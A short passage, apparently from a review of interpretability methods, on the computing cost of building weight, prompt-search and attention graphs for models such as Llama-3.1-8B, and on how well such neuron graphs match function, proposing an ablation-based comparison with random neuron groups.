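The weight graph needs no data, but it still takes a lot of computation for a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of perceptron neurons in different layers, and each pair could be coupled. The search by prompts needs a forward and a backward pass for each of ten million prompts, but keeps at most 150 neurons per prompt. For attention graphs, computing time grows quickly with the length of the text. Noël reports that a full calculation for 10,000 tokens takes 47 seconds and an approximate one takes 0.8 seconds. The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every hidden neuron, so listing the regions is practical only for very small networks.

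The graphs also differ in how closely they relate to function. Shilov and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues select neurons or edges by their estimated effect on the output, then check the selection by intervening. A weight graph includes every connection, whether or not the model uses it. Because Shilov and colleagues have published their code and an explorer for the groups, researchers could measure how much connection weight leaves each group that passed the ablation tests and compare it with the weight leaving random groups of the same size in the same layers. This would test how often a separate function in a language model coincides with a sparse cut.
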